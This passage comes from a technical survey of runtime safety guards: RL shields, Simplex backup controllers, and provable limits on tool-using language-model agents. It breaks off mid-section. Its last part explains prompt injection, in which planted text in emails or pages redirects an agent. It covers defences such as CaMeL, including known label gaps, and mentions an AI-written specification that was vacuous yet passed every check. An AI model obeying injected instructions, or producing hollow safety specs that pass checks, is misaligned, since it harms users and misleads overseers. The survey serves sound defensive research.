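One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to minimise the energy used for heating. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Computing the shield takes five steps:

1. Engineers write an abstract model of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The model leaves out the heater, which has no bearing on safety.
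2. They turn the safety rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine with a finite number of states. Its state records how recently the valve changed, and it enters an error state if anything breaks the rule.
3. A program combines the model and the automaton into a game, which here has 602 states. In each round, the surroundings pick any flow that the model allows, and the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if it ever reaches the error state.
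4. The program works backwards from the error state. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the system does, the surroundings can force it into the error state or a state already marked. When there is nothing left to mark, the remaining states are those from which the system can stay safe forever.
5. In each of these safe states, the shield permits every action that is certain to lead to another safe state.

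For example, if the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for another second, the level could reach 100, so this state is dangerous. The same is true of 96 litres with two seconds left and 94 litres with three. The shield therefore stops the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a tank with 3 litres could run dry if the valve were closed for three seconds.

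The shield blocks opening the valve at 95 litres even when this would be safe because only 1 litre a second would flow in. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment the model allows, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Reducing these false rejections therefore requires a more precise model, such as one that includes flow meter readings.

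Computing this shield took less than a second. In simulation, agents learned an optimal policy with or without it, but the shield made learning significantly faster.

### How much risk to permit

A worst-case shield blocks an action even if an accident is extremely unlikely, and in some situations no action passes. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore used a model with probabilities. For each action, a *probabilistic shield* calculates the chance of staying safe for a set number of steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. *TEMPEST* (2021), which presents a tool for computing shields, gives this rule for permitting an action:

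safety probability of the action ≥ λ × best safety probability available

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions:

| Safety probability | λ = 0.995 (limit 0.994) | λ = 0.98 (limit 0.979) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | permitted | permitted |
| 0.99 | blocked | permitted |
| 0.95 | blocked | blocked |

Values of λ closer to 1 make the shield stricter. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move.

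The original rule from Jansen and colleagues instead compares failure probabilities, permitting an action if δ times its failure probability is no more than the lowest failure probability among the available actions. The three actions above fail with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, so setting δ to 0.98 permits only the safest one. Permitting the 1% action as well would require a δ of 0.1 or less. If one action has no risk, this rule blocks every action with a nonzero risk. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule it belongs to.

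Designers can also set a fixed limit that is the same in every state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that this is stricter than a relative limit of the same value. If the safest action is 75% safe, a fixed limit of 60% blocks any action less than 60% safe, while a relative limit of 0.6 permits actions that are only 45% safe. A fixed limit can also block every action, in which case the shield must allow the safest one.

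None of these rules limits the total risk over many decisions. The shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will be careful afterwards, but then lets it take another risk at the next step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, gives an example in which a risky action meets the specification if taken once but breaks it if taken at every step, and the shield permits it every time.

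If each decision has a 1% chance of causing an accident, 100 decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. For a battery controller that makes a decision every hour, keeping the yearly accident risk below 1% means keeping the risk per decision below about 1 in 870,000. A safeguard could track the risk already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues write that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

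### When a shield raises return

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The player gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. The results are from 300 training games in each maze:

| Maze | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute shield |
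|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the smallest maze, about 800 of the 895 points gained come from winning more often and being caught less often. The gain therefore depends heavily on the penalty the researchers set for failure. In the largest maze, neither agent ever won, but the score still rose by 469 points, presumably because the shielded player survived long enough to collect more dots.

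The baseline was weak, though. It was a simple agent that used three hand-picked features of the game, and a better agent with more than 300 games of practice might have learned to avoid the ghosts by itself.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) provides a better comparison. The researchers trained neural networks to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. A network trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games when it played without one and 913 when a shield was added. Measured in wins, retained value was 1.05, so the penalty was minus 5%.

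A shield can also speed up learning by preventing crashes that would force the agent to start again. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that shielded attempts last longer, which helps most when rewards are rare.

More recent experiments also find little or no penalty. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a slippery grid with pools of lava. Those with shields earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

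*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. In its tests, shields improved both average and worst-case performance when data was scarce. With enough data, agents did about equally well with or without a shield, so shielding didn't prevent them from finding near-optimal policies.

Most of these tasks penalise the agent for the same accidents that the shield prevents, so safe actions usually increase its reward too. In the battery task, however, charging past the ceiling earns money at once, while the damage to the cells might never reduce the controller's reward. A shield would then lower the measured return even if it worked perfectly. The negative performance penalties found in games are therefore weak evidence about tasks where breaking the rule increases the reward.

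### When a shield gets in the way

In Snake, a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight danger. This gave the other snake time to eat its own apples and win. During training, agents earned slightly less with the 1% limit than with a 50% limit.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe a similar result in their review, for a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With shields that permitted a 3% or 5% risk of a crash over the next 20 moves, the drone could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. A shield that permitted no risk forced it to fly all the way round a building, and it earned less reward than with the other two shields.

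The shield's choice of replacement action also affects performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two areas of a grid without hitting walls or another robot. When the shield replaced unsafe moves with arbitrary safe ones, the robot settled on a needlessly long path. It found the best path only when it gave the shield a ranked list of three moves and received no penalty for the blocked ones.

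Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again once progress resumes. This recovers some return, but the agent takes more risk while the shield is loose.

An agent may also learn to depend on its shield. Könighofer and colleagues tested Snake networks with and without the shield after training:

| Training | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
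|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Same shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit and the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

An agent that a shield keeps from crashing in training doesn't learn what to avoid. Penalising the agent for blocked actions helped, but it still did worse than the network that had learned from its own crashes. An agent trained with a shield therefore still needs it after deployment, and if the shield fails, the agent may be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

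### Ten billion positions

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving things. If five agents move on a floor with 100 cells, there are 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, combinations of positions. A sixth agent raises this to 10¹². According to Koenighofer and colleagues' review, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, so an exact shield for five agents on this floor is already close to the limit.

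Jansen and colleagues made the problem smaller by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as which dots the player has already eaten. For the classic Pac-Man maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². They also checked each ghost separately and combined the results. On a floor with 100 cells, the player and one ghost have 10⁴ joint positions, so checking four ghosts separately means considering 4 × 10⁴ positions instead of 10¹⁰.

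Finally, Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead. A short horizon saves computation and limits how much the model's errors build up, but it can miss a trap that takes longer to close. They found that, with three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player before it could win. Checking each ghost separately might also miss traps, since one ghost could leave open an escape route that another blocks.

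An *online shield* saves work by examining only situations that are about to arise. In Snake, the player makes a decision only at crossings, so Könighofer and colleagues' shield checks the options for the next crossing while the snake is still moving towards it. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead:

| Steps ahead | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
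| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing a shield in advance for horizons close to 30 would take days, because there are thousands of situations to check, but the system would then only have to look up each answer in a table. An online shield has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for the answer, such as the hourly battery controller. Engineers who need an immediate response can switch to a verified backup controller instead.

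### Learned and softer shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) presents a shield that avoids exact calculations and makes risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. It can use uncertain sensor readings, and an agent can be trained with it using the usual methods. The shield reduces danger but doesn't rule it out.

Other shields can start without a finished model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that estimates the model from the agent's own experience and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes. It makes pessimistic assumptions where the estimates are uncertain. Learning the model from experience reduces modelling work, but the agent begins with either little protection or a lot of unnecessary caution, depending on how the shield treats situations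 it has no data about.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) replaces the calculation with a *critic*, a component that learns to estimate how likely a whole course of action is to break the rules. The agent had to cross a large map while avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, the roads around a school. It quickly learned an optimal policy and committed 87% and 83% fewer violations than the only two other methods that consistently completed the task. Training the critic beforehand reduced violations almost to zero.

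A probabilistic logic shield also had few violations on the same map, but its agent never learned to complete the task. Counting only violations would make the shield look like a success. The agent with the learned critic completed the task, but the critic's safety estimates aren't backed by a proof, so a low violation rate in these tests doesn't provide the guarantee that a verified shield would.

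## Simplex architectures that switch to a backup controller

The speed of a car or an aircraft varies continuously, so engineers can't list every state as they could for the water tank. For such machines they often use a *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
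- a switch that gives the backup control before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover

Lui Sha set out the general idea in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For instance, a program could sort a list with a fast, unverified method, then check the result and use a slow, verified method if the check fails. Physical systems are harder because nobody can take back a bad command, so the switch has to rely on predictions.

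The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a learned controller's capability from its authority, meaning its power to affect the physical system. If a car's backup can only brake, a far more capable network can still drive whenever braking would be enough to avoid an accident.

### How much speed the guarantee costs

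Suppose a vehicle sees 40 m ahead and its backup brakes in a straight line. It can always stop within the distance it sees if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ 40

Here v is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed the switch can allow:

v = a(√(τ² + 80/a) − τ)

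The brakes manage 8 m/s² on a dry road, but the engineers can guarantee only 6 m/s² because the road might be wet.

| Delay | Assumed braking | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 24.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 21.6 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 21.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 19.1 m/s |

Together, the longer delay and the cautious braking figure lower the vehicle's speed limit by 5.4 m/s, or 22%, so a trip made at the limit takes 28% longer. The delay accounts for 2.9 m/s of the loss if it is added to the calculation first and 2.2 m/s if it is added second, and the cautious braking figure accounts for the rest. Averaged over the two orders, each accounts for about half.

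The two halves of the loss need different remedies. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but the engineers still wouldn't know how slippery the road is. On a dry road, a vehicle travelling at 21 m/s with the longer delay would stop in 38 m, so refusing that speed is a false rejection, and avoiding it requires measuring the road's grip. A sensor with a range of 62 m would make up for both losses, since the vehicle could then drive at 24.5 m/s even under the most pessimistic assumptions in the table.

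The delay in the formula has to be the longest possible one, not the average. This is awkward for neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software and graphics processors that run them are built for average speed, and their delays vary widely. Nesti and colleagues put the network and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same chip. If the network misses a deadline, the backup takes over, so a late answer doesn't delay the brakes.

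### Checking a recovery plan before each command

One formula describes the whole recoverable region for this vehicle. For more complicated machines, engineers often settle for a simple shape that fits inside the region, such as an ellipsoid. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a US Air Force tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn that regions found in advance may greatly underestimate the true one. The problem gets worse as the number of variables grows. For example, the largest circle inside a square fills 79% of it, but the largest ball inside a cube fills only 8% in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve. The loss of performance should be smaller than the loss of volume, because a good controller spends most of its time near the middle of the region.

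Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid computing the region at all. Before each command, their system looks for one recovery plan that works from the present state:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state that is safe forever. For the vehicle, the plan might be to drive on for one step and then brake to a halt.
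3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and both the decision module and the model of the machine are correct. Neither controller needs verification, so both can be neural networks, but the system has to do more checking at run time.

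The main controller provably keeps control throughout, with no performance penalty, if it always proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the backup finds a recovery plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. A real system loses performance to the extent that it falls short of any of these conditions.

They tried the method on simulated F-16s that start in a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions, designed for two aircraft and sometimes wrong with more:

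| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than when the system also checked the plans, because checking let the aircraft fly closer to the limit. But these simulations assumed a perfect model of the aircraft. A margin of half a foot would leave no room for gusts or sensor errors, and a larger margin would bring back some of the detours.

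### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A filter like the battery's instead picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Such a filter often uses a *control barrier function* to decide which commands to permit. This is a number h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. The barrier functions described earlier for neural certificates use the opposite sign. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

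For a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance left over after full braking. A common rule is that h may fall at a rate of at most γh, where the designer chooses γ. Since d falls at rate v, the rule limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

If the vehicle approaches at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², a Simplex switch would let it continue until it was 25 m away and then brake fully. With γ at 1 per second, the filter forbids acceleration at 45 m and requires gentle braking of 2 m/s² at 40 m. The filter makes the smallest permitted change at each moment, but it starts much earlier than the switch. Raising γ to 2 delays its first intervention at this speed until 35 m, after which the braking must be harder.

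Hobbs and colleagues prefer safety filters where abrupt switching would wear out equipment or upset passengers. They write that a filter's smooth output eliminates *chatter*, which is rapid jumping between two commands. That may depend on how engineers build the filter, because *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters. The same paper recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power.

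Filters are also difficult to write by hand and often hard to scale or move to another system, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a paper about a US Air Force project. The project's team therefore made software that calculates the necessary derivatives automatically.

### How long the checks take

For simple models, the delay from checking is negligible. Mehmood and colleagues checked a plan for seven robots in 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, allowing for either sensor errors or disturbances. Adding 2 milliseconds to the braking example would lower the speed limit by less than 0.02 m/s.

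The F-16 model needs far more computation. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In those two seconds, a laptop simulating 15 aircraft one after another could cover only about seven seconds of flight, whereas flying across the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or several processors would help, and if a check didn't finish in time, the aircraft would stay on its stored plan.

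Spacecraft have slow processors, so the type of check matters more. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) tested switches and filters, each with either a precomputed region or simulated recoveries. All four combinations kept the spacecraft safe in real time, but switches and precomputed regions needed less computation. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), a filter that simulated recoveries took roughly 37 times as long as one with a precomputed region when it used fine time steps, and about four times as long when the steps were ten times coarser. Coarser steps weaken the guarantee, because the spacecraft might break a rule between the moments checked.

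### How often learned controllers need the backup

In the largest experiment, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. The study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, involved the US Air Force's research laboratory. The table shows results for one learning algorithm with one type of Simplex backup, which was active throughout training. Each row is an average over ten agents.

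| Task | Penalty in training for triggering the backup | Success with backup | Success without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | either | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The last row is the most useful for estimating a penalty, because those agents could dock well without the backup. Adding it lowered their success rate by 3 percentage points, for a retained value of 0.97, but the agents varied so much that the true effect could be zero. In two dimensions, many agents came to depend on the backup, like the Snake players trained with shields.

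The type of safeguard used in training also mattered. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with a filter that simulated recoveries did not improve. Hamilton and colleagues found switches more effective for training than filters because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more. The agents that did best when tested without a backup had generally trained without one, with a penalty for breaking the rules.

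Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to distrust reports that safeguards improve performance. When they re-ran earlier studies with the original code, they found that some had given the safe method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

More recent results are encouraging, at least for small systems. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that set both each command and the wait before the next one. On three simulated machines, the learned controllers with a backup waited 1.45 to 3.5 times as long, on average, as a classical method that calculates each interval from a stability formula. Longer waits save communication and computing, so the learned controllers improved on the classical method in this respect.

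The backup rarely took over. With one learning algorithm it never did, and with another, the best version saved during training used it for 0.04% of steps in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. With the second algorithm, a large reward for long waits could eventually push the controllers past the safe limit, and the backup then had to keep intervening. Rare use doesn't prove that the backup has no performance penalty, because training penalised each override heavily and may have taught the controllers to be cautious. But removing the backup made the waits shorter, so the backup seems to have improved performance in these tasks.

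Haroon and colleagues' proof covers a simplified, linear model of each machine near its balance point. The proof fails for their most complex example, a drone with twelve variables. The learned controller flew that drone without triggering the backup, but they had no proof that the backup would have worked if needed.

### When to hand control back

The cost of a backup depends on how long it stays in control as well as how often it takes over. If it is in control for a fraction f of the time and delivers a fraction r of the main controller's value during that time, then

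retained value = 1 − f(1 − r)

Suppose a delivery robot's backup stops it once an hour, so r is zero. If the robot resumes after ten seconds, it loses 0.3% of its value. If it waits ten minutes for a person to inspect it, it loses 17%, even though the switch is equally sensitive in both cases.

Hobbs and colleagues call a switch *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the danger passes, and *latched* if it waits for a separate condition. Unlatched switches lose less time but may chatter, since the main controller often repeats the command that caused the problem. A common compromise, called *hysteresis*, is to return control only once the system is well inside the safe region. In the braking example, the backup might take over at 19.1 m/s and return control at 18 m/s.

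Mehmood and colleagues' system returns control as soon as a new plan passes the check. In a test with 12 robots crossing a circle, the decision module rejected ten plans, but all the robots still reached their targets without colliding. In a test with seven robots, the researchers kept the backup in control after one rejection. The backup kept the robots apart, but its plan moved them out of the circle instead of to their targets.

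### Auto GCAS and the 1.5-second limit

The best flight evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16, in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The switch is latched, so the system holds the manoeuvre until the path ahead is clear.

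The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

In 1995, researchers tested what counts as interference by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they defined a recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could avoid the ground. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 310 m in that time, so any allowance for errors in the map, sensors or predicted flight path has to fit within that distance. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

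The system met this demand in testing. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 141 hours of test flights and 1,600 automatic recoveries. On the final flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up desert dust without a nuisance activation.

The benefits are large. After the system was developed but before it entered service, Air Force Materiel Command counted 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost in crashes of this kind since 1979. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the system recovered his aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The penalty is close to zero for a pilot who rarely notices the system, and counting the aircraft saved, the system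 is a net benefit.

But Auto GCAS achieves this partly by not offering a guarantee in every situation. It doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a system it relies on has failed. The laboratory says it can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes, whereas a guaranteed-safe design would need a specification and a bound that covered the remaining cases too. Auto GCAS also took a long time to develop. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) describes tests that were still continuing more than 25 years after the Department of Defense, NASA and Lockheed Martin began working on it together.

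### When stopping isn't safe

A stationary vehicle usually stays safe without further effort, so its recovery plan only has to cover the few seconds until it stops. An aircraft falls if it stops flying, so its backup controller needs a maneuver the aircraft can keep doing, and the system has to reserve the space and fuel for that maneuver at all times.

Mehmood and colleagues' F-16s start with a plan to fly in circles. Flying at 807 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second, the sharpest turn their collision-avoidance system orders, each aircraft takes two minutes to complete a circle more than 9 km across, whereas the vehicle in the braking example needs 40 m of clear road. Unless the aircraft coordinate their circles, the main controller must avoid any place where the whole circle isn't clear, which rules out many efficient routes through crowded airspace or narrow valleys. Circling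 also uses fuel, so it only gives people time to find a permanent solution.

The check also becomes harder. The decision module has to simulate the flight until the aircraft reaches a pattern it can prove safe, which gives errors in the model and sensors longer to build up. Allowing for those errors requires larger margins and earlier interventions.

A fallback can keep a system moving with little penalty. Hobbs and colleagues describe orbits in which, in their idealised model, a spacecraft can circle another at a safe distance indefinitely without using fuel. The penalty is high when the fallback uses up something scarce or is itself dangerous. A car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may be hit from behind, so its backup might have to steer to the side of the road first, which requires a clear lane and a much more detailed model of the surrounding traffic.

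## Provable limits on language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out requests by calling tools, such as software that reads files, sends email or pays bills. Engineers can verify a backup controller because they have equations for how the vehicle responds, but they have no comparable equations for a language model. Current neural-network verifiers also can't handle models of that size. Researchers therefore prove properties of the ordinary software between the model and its tools.

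*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes that the model may return any action, and proves that the software around it lets only permitted actions through. The proof would still hold if the model became far more capable or tried to cause harm. It does not cover effects that bypass the software.

### How CaMeL turns a request into a program

Many of these designs are a response to *prompt injection*, where a web page or email contains instructions and the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, deals with this by separating the planning from the reading. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, an example from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

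1. A *privileged* model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A *quarantined* model, which can't call any tools, reads the notes and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where it came from, and anything computed from it gets the same labels.
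5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might forbid sending anything derived from private data to a person who isn't allowed to read that data.

Text in the notes can distort the summary and affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

This protection depends on the interpreter labelling everything correctly, which nobody has proved. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found information flows that CaMeL's labels miss. They also note that CaMeL's creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents instruct each other, so Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the design to protect a whole group of agents.

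### Tasks that CaMeL can no longer do

Most measurements put CaMeL's task performance below that of an undefended agent, though *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the two as comparable. The table shows task success with no attack under way, measured on all or part of AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| Tasks and model | Comparison | Success before | Success after | Retained value |
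|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, GPT-4o | no defence, then CaMeL | 83.0% | 53.6% | 0.65 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies, then with | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0.56 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policies, then with | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0.53 |
| Messaging, TypeGuard (a similar system) | without policies, then with | 71.4% | 38.1% | 0.53 |

The GPT-4o row comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025). They compared their own baseline with CaMeL's published result because they couldn't fully reproduce that result. The other rows come from Garby and colleagues, whose banking results cover only 16 tasks, each run three times. The margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points either way.

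One of two reasons CaMeL completes fewer tasks is that its privileged model has to plan before it has seen any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already allows for that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues isolated this loss by running CaMeL with no policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Extending the protection to the whole group of agents lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

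Planning ahead also requires some engineering work. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output without seeing an example, so someone must first document every tool's output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job.

The other reason is that policies forbid some tasks outright. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the amount and the recipient come from an untrusted source, so a strict policy blocks the payment. A better model doesn't help with this. GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with the policies on.

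*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower figure for CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. SecureClaw itself, which lets the model see each result before choosing its next action, completed 59. The CaMeL run used an adapted version of the released code, which may explain some of the gap.

The size of the penalty also depends on whether the agent is under attack. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table, the undefended agent's success falls from 83.0% to 50.0% under attack, while CaMeL's is 54.5%. Compared with the undefended agent under attack, CaMeL has no penalty and perhaps a small gain. The same table includes a filter that deletes suspicious text from tool results. The filter has no formal proof, but it kept success at 74.1% without attacks and stopped every attack in the test. A buyer who trusted the test would have little reason to give up another 20 points for CaMeL, but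 Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that the attacks in these benchmarks are weak.

### Extra tokens

Language models process text in *tokens*, or word fragments, and providers charge by the token. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, so it uses more than four times as many tokens per completed task.

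Output grows much faster when the agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares token counts on 17 such tasks:

| | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.80 million | 13,000 |
| CaMeL | 2.95 million | 456,000 |

Output tokens rise 35-fold because the plan must cover every window or message that might appear. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost rises about 2.8-fold. If AI prices keep falling at their recent rate, then in five to eight months the protected agent would cost what the unprotected one costs today.

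### Proving the interpreter or the list of actions

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that changing the untrusted data can't change the probabilities of any result labeled as independent of it, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

Their agent performed about as well as CaMeL without policies, although its own checks were always on. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking runs. It debugs each plan on a simulated bank before running it on the real one, which also prevents a half-finished plan from making the same payment twice. A plan may also *endorse* a piece of outside data, declaring in advance that it can be treated as trusted. When the researchers removed endorsement, success with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. That is still above CaMeL's 37.5%, so much of CaMeL's loss may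 come from its particular rules, though 16 tasks are too few to be sure.

Endorsement weakens the guarantee. Two of 1,296 runs under attack ended badly, both in a task where the user had told the agent to make any payment requested in a file. Labels provide no way to tell a genuine request from a false one in the same file.

Moon and Varshney verify a simpler property of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The language model can only choose from four types of action. The policy allows it to read files in one folder, call tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. The proof has two parts. One shows that an abstract model of the framework never breaks the policy, whatever actions the language model picks. The other shows that every step of a more detailed model matches a permitted step of the abstract one. Dafny checks both parts and compiles the verified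 code to Python.

| Design | What its creators prove | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | no formal theorem | the interpreter tracks every flow, and the policies are right |
| LLMbda | untrusted data has no influence beyond what the plan endorses | developers label every source correctly and guard every sensitive tool |
| Containment Verification | every action that gets through obeys the policy | every effect passes through the verified code, and Dafny and its compiler are correct |

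Moon and Varshney contrast their work with VeriGuard, which verifies AI-generated policy code, and AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that a monitor enforces at run time. A proof that policy code applies its rule correctly doesn't show that every action reaches that code, which is what Moon and Varshney set out to prove.

Moon and Varshney's proofs took little computation. Before deployment, AI models wrote them using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Checking a file path against a folder name while the agent runs should take almost no time relative to a language-model call. Moon and Varshney don't measure task success, but the guarantee limits performance because the agent can't do anything that requires an action missing from the list. Adding a general command line to the list would restore those abilities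 but make the guarantee nearly worthless.

The specification remained a weak point. In some runs, the AI writing it had a template with no suitable field for the agent's sensitive action, so it left the field blank. The resulting safety property was vacuous but passed all three automatic quality checks.

### Checking facts only when the action is risky

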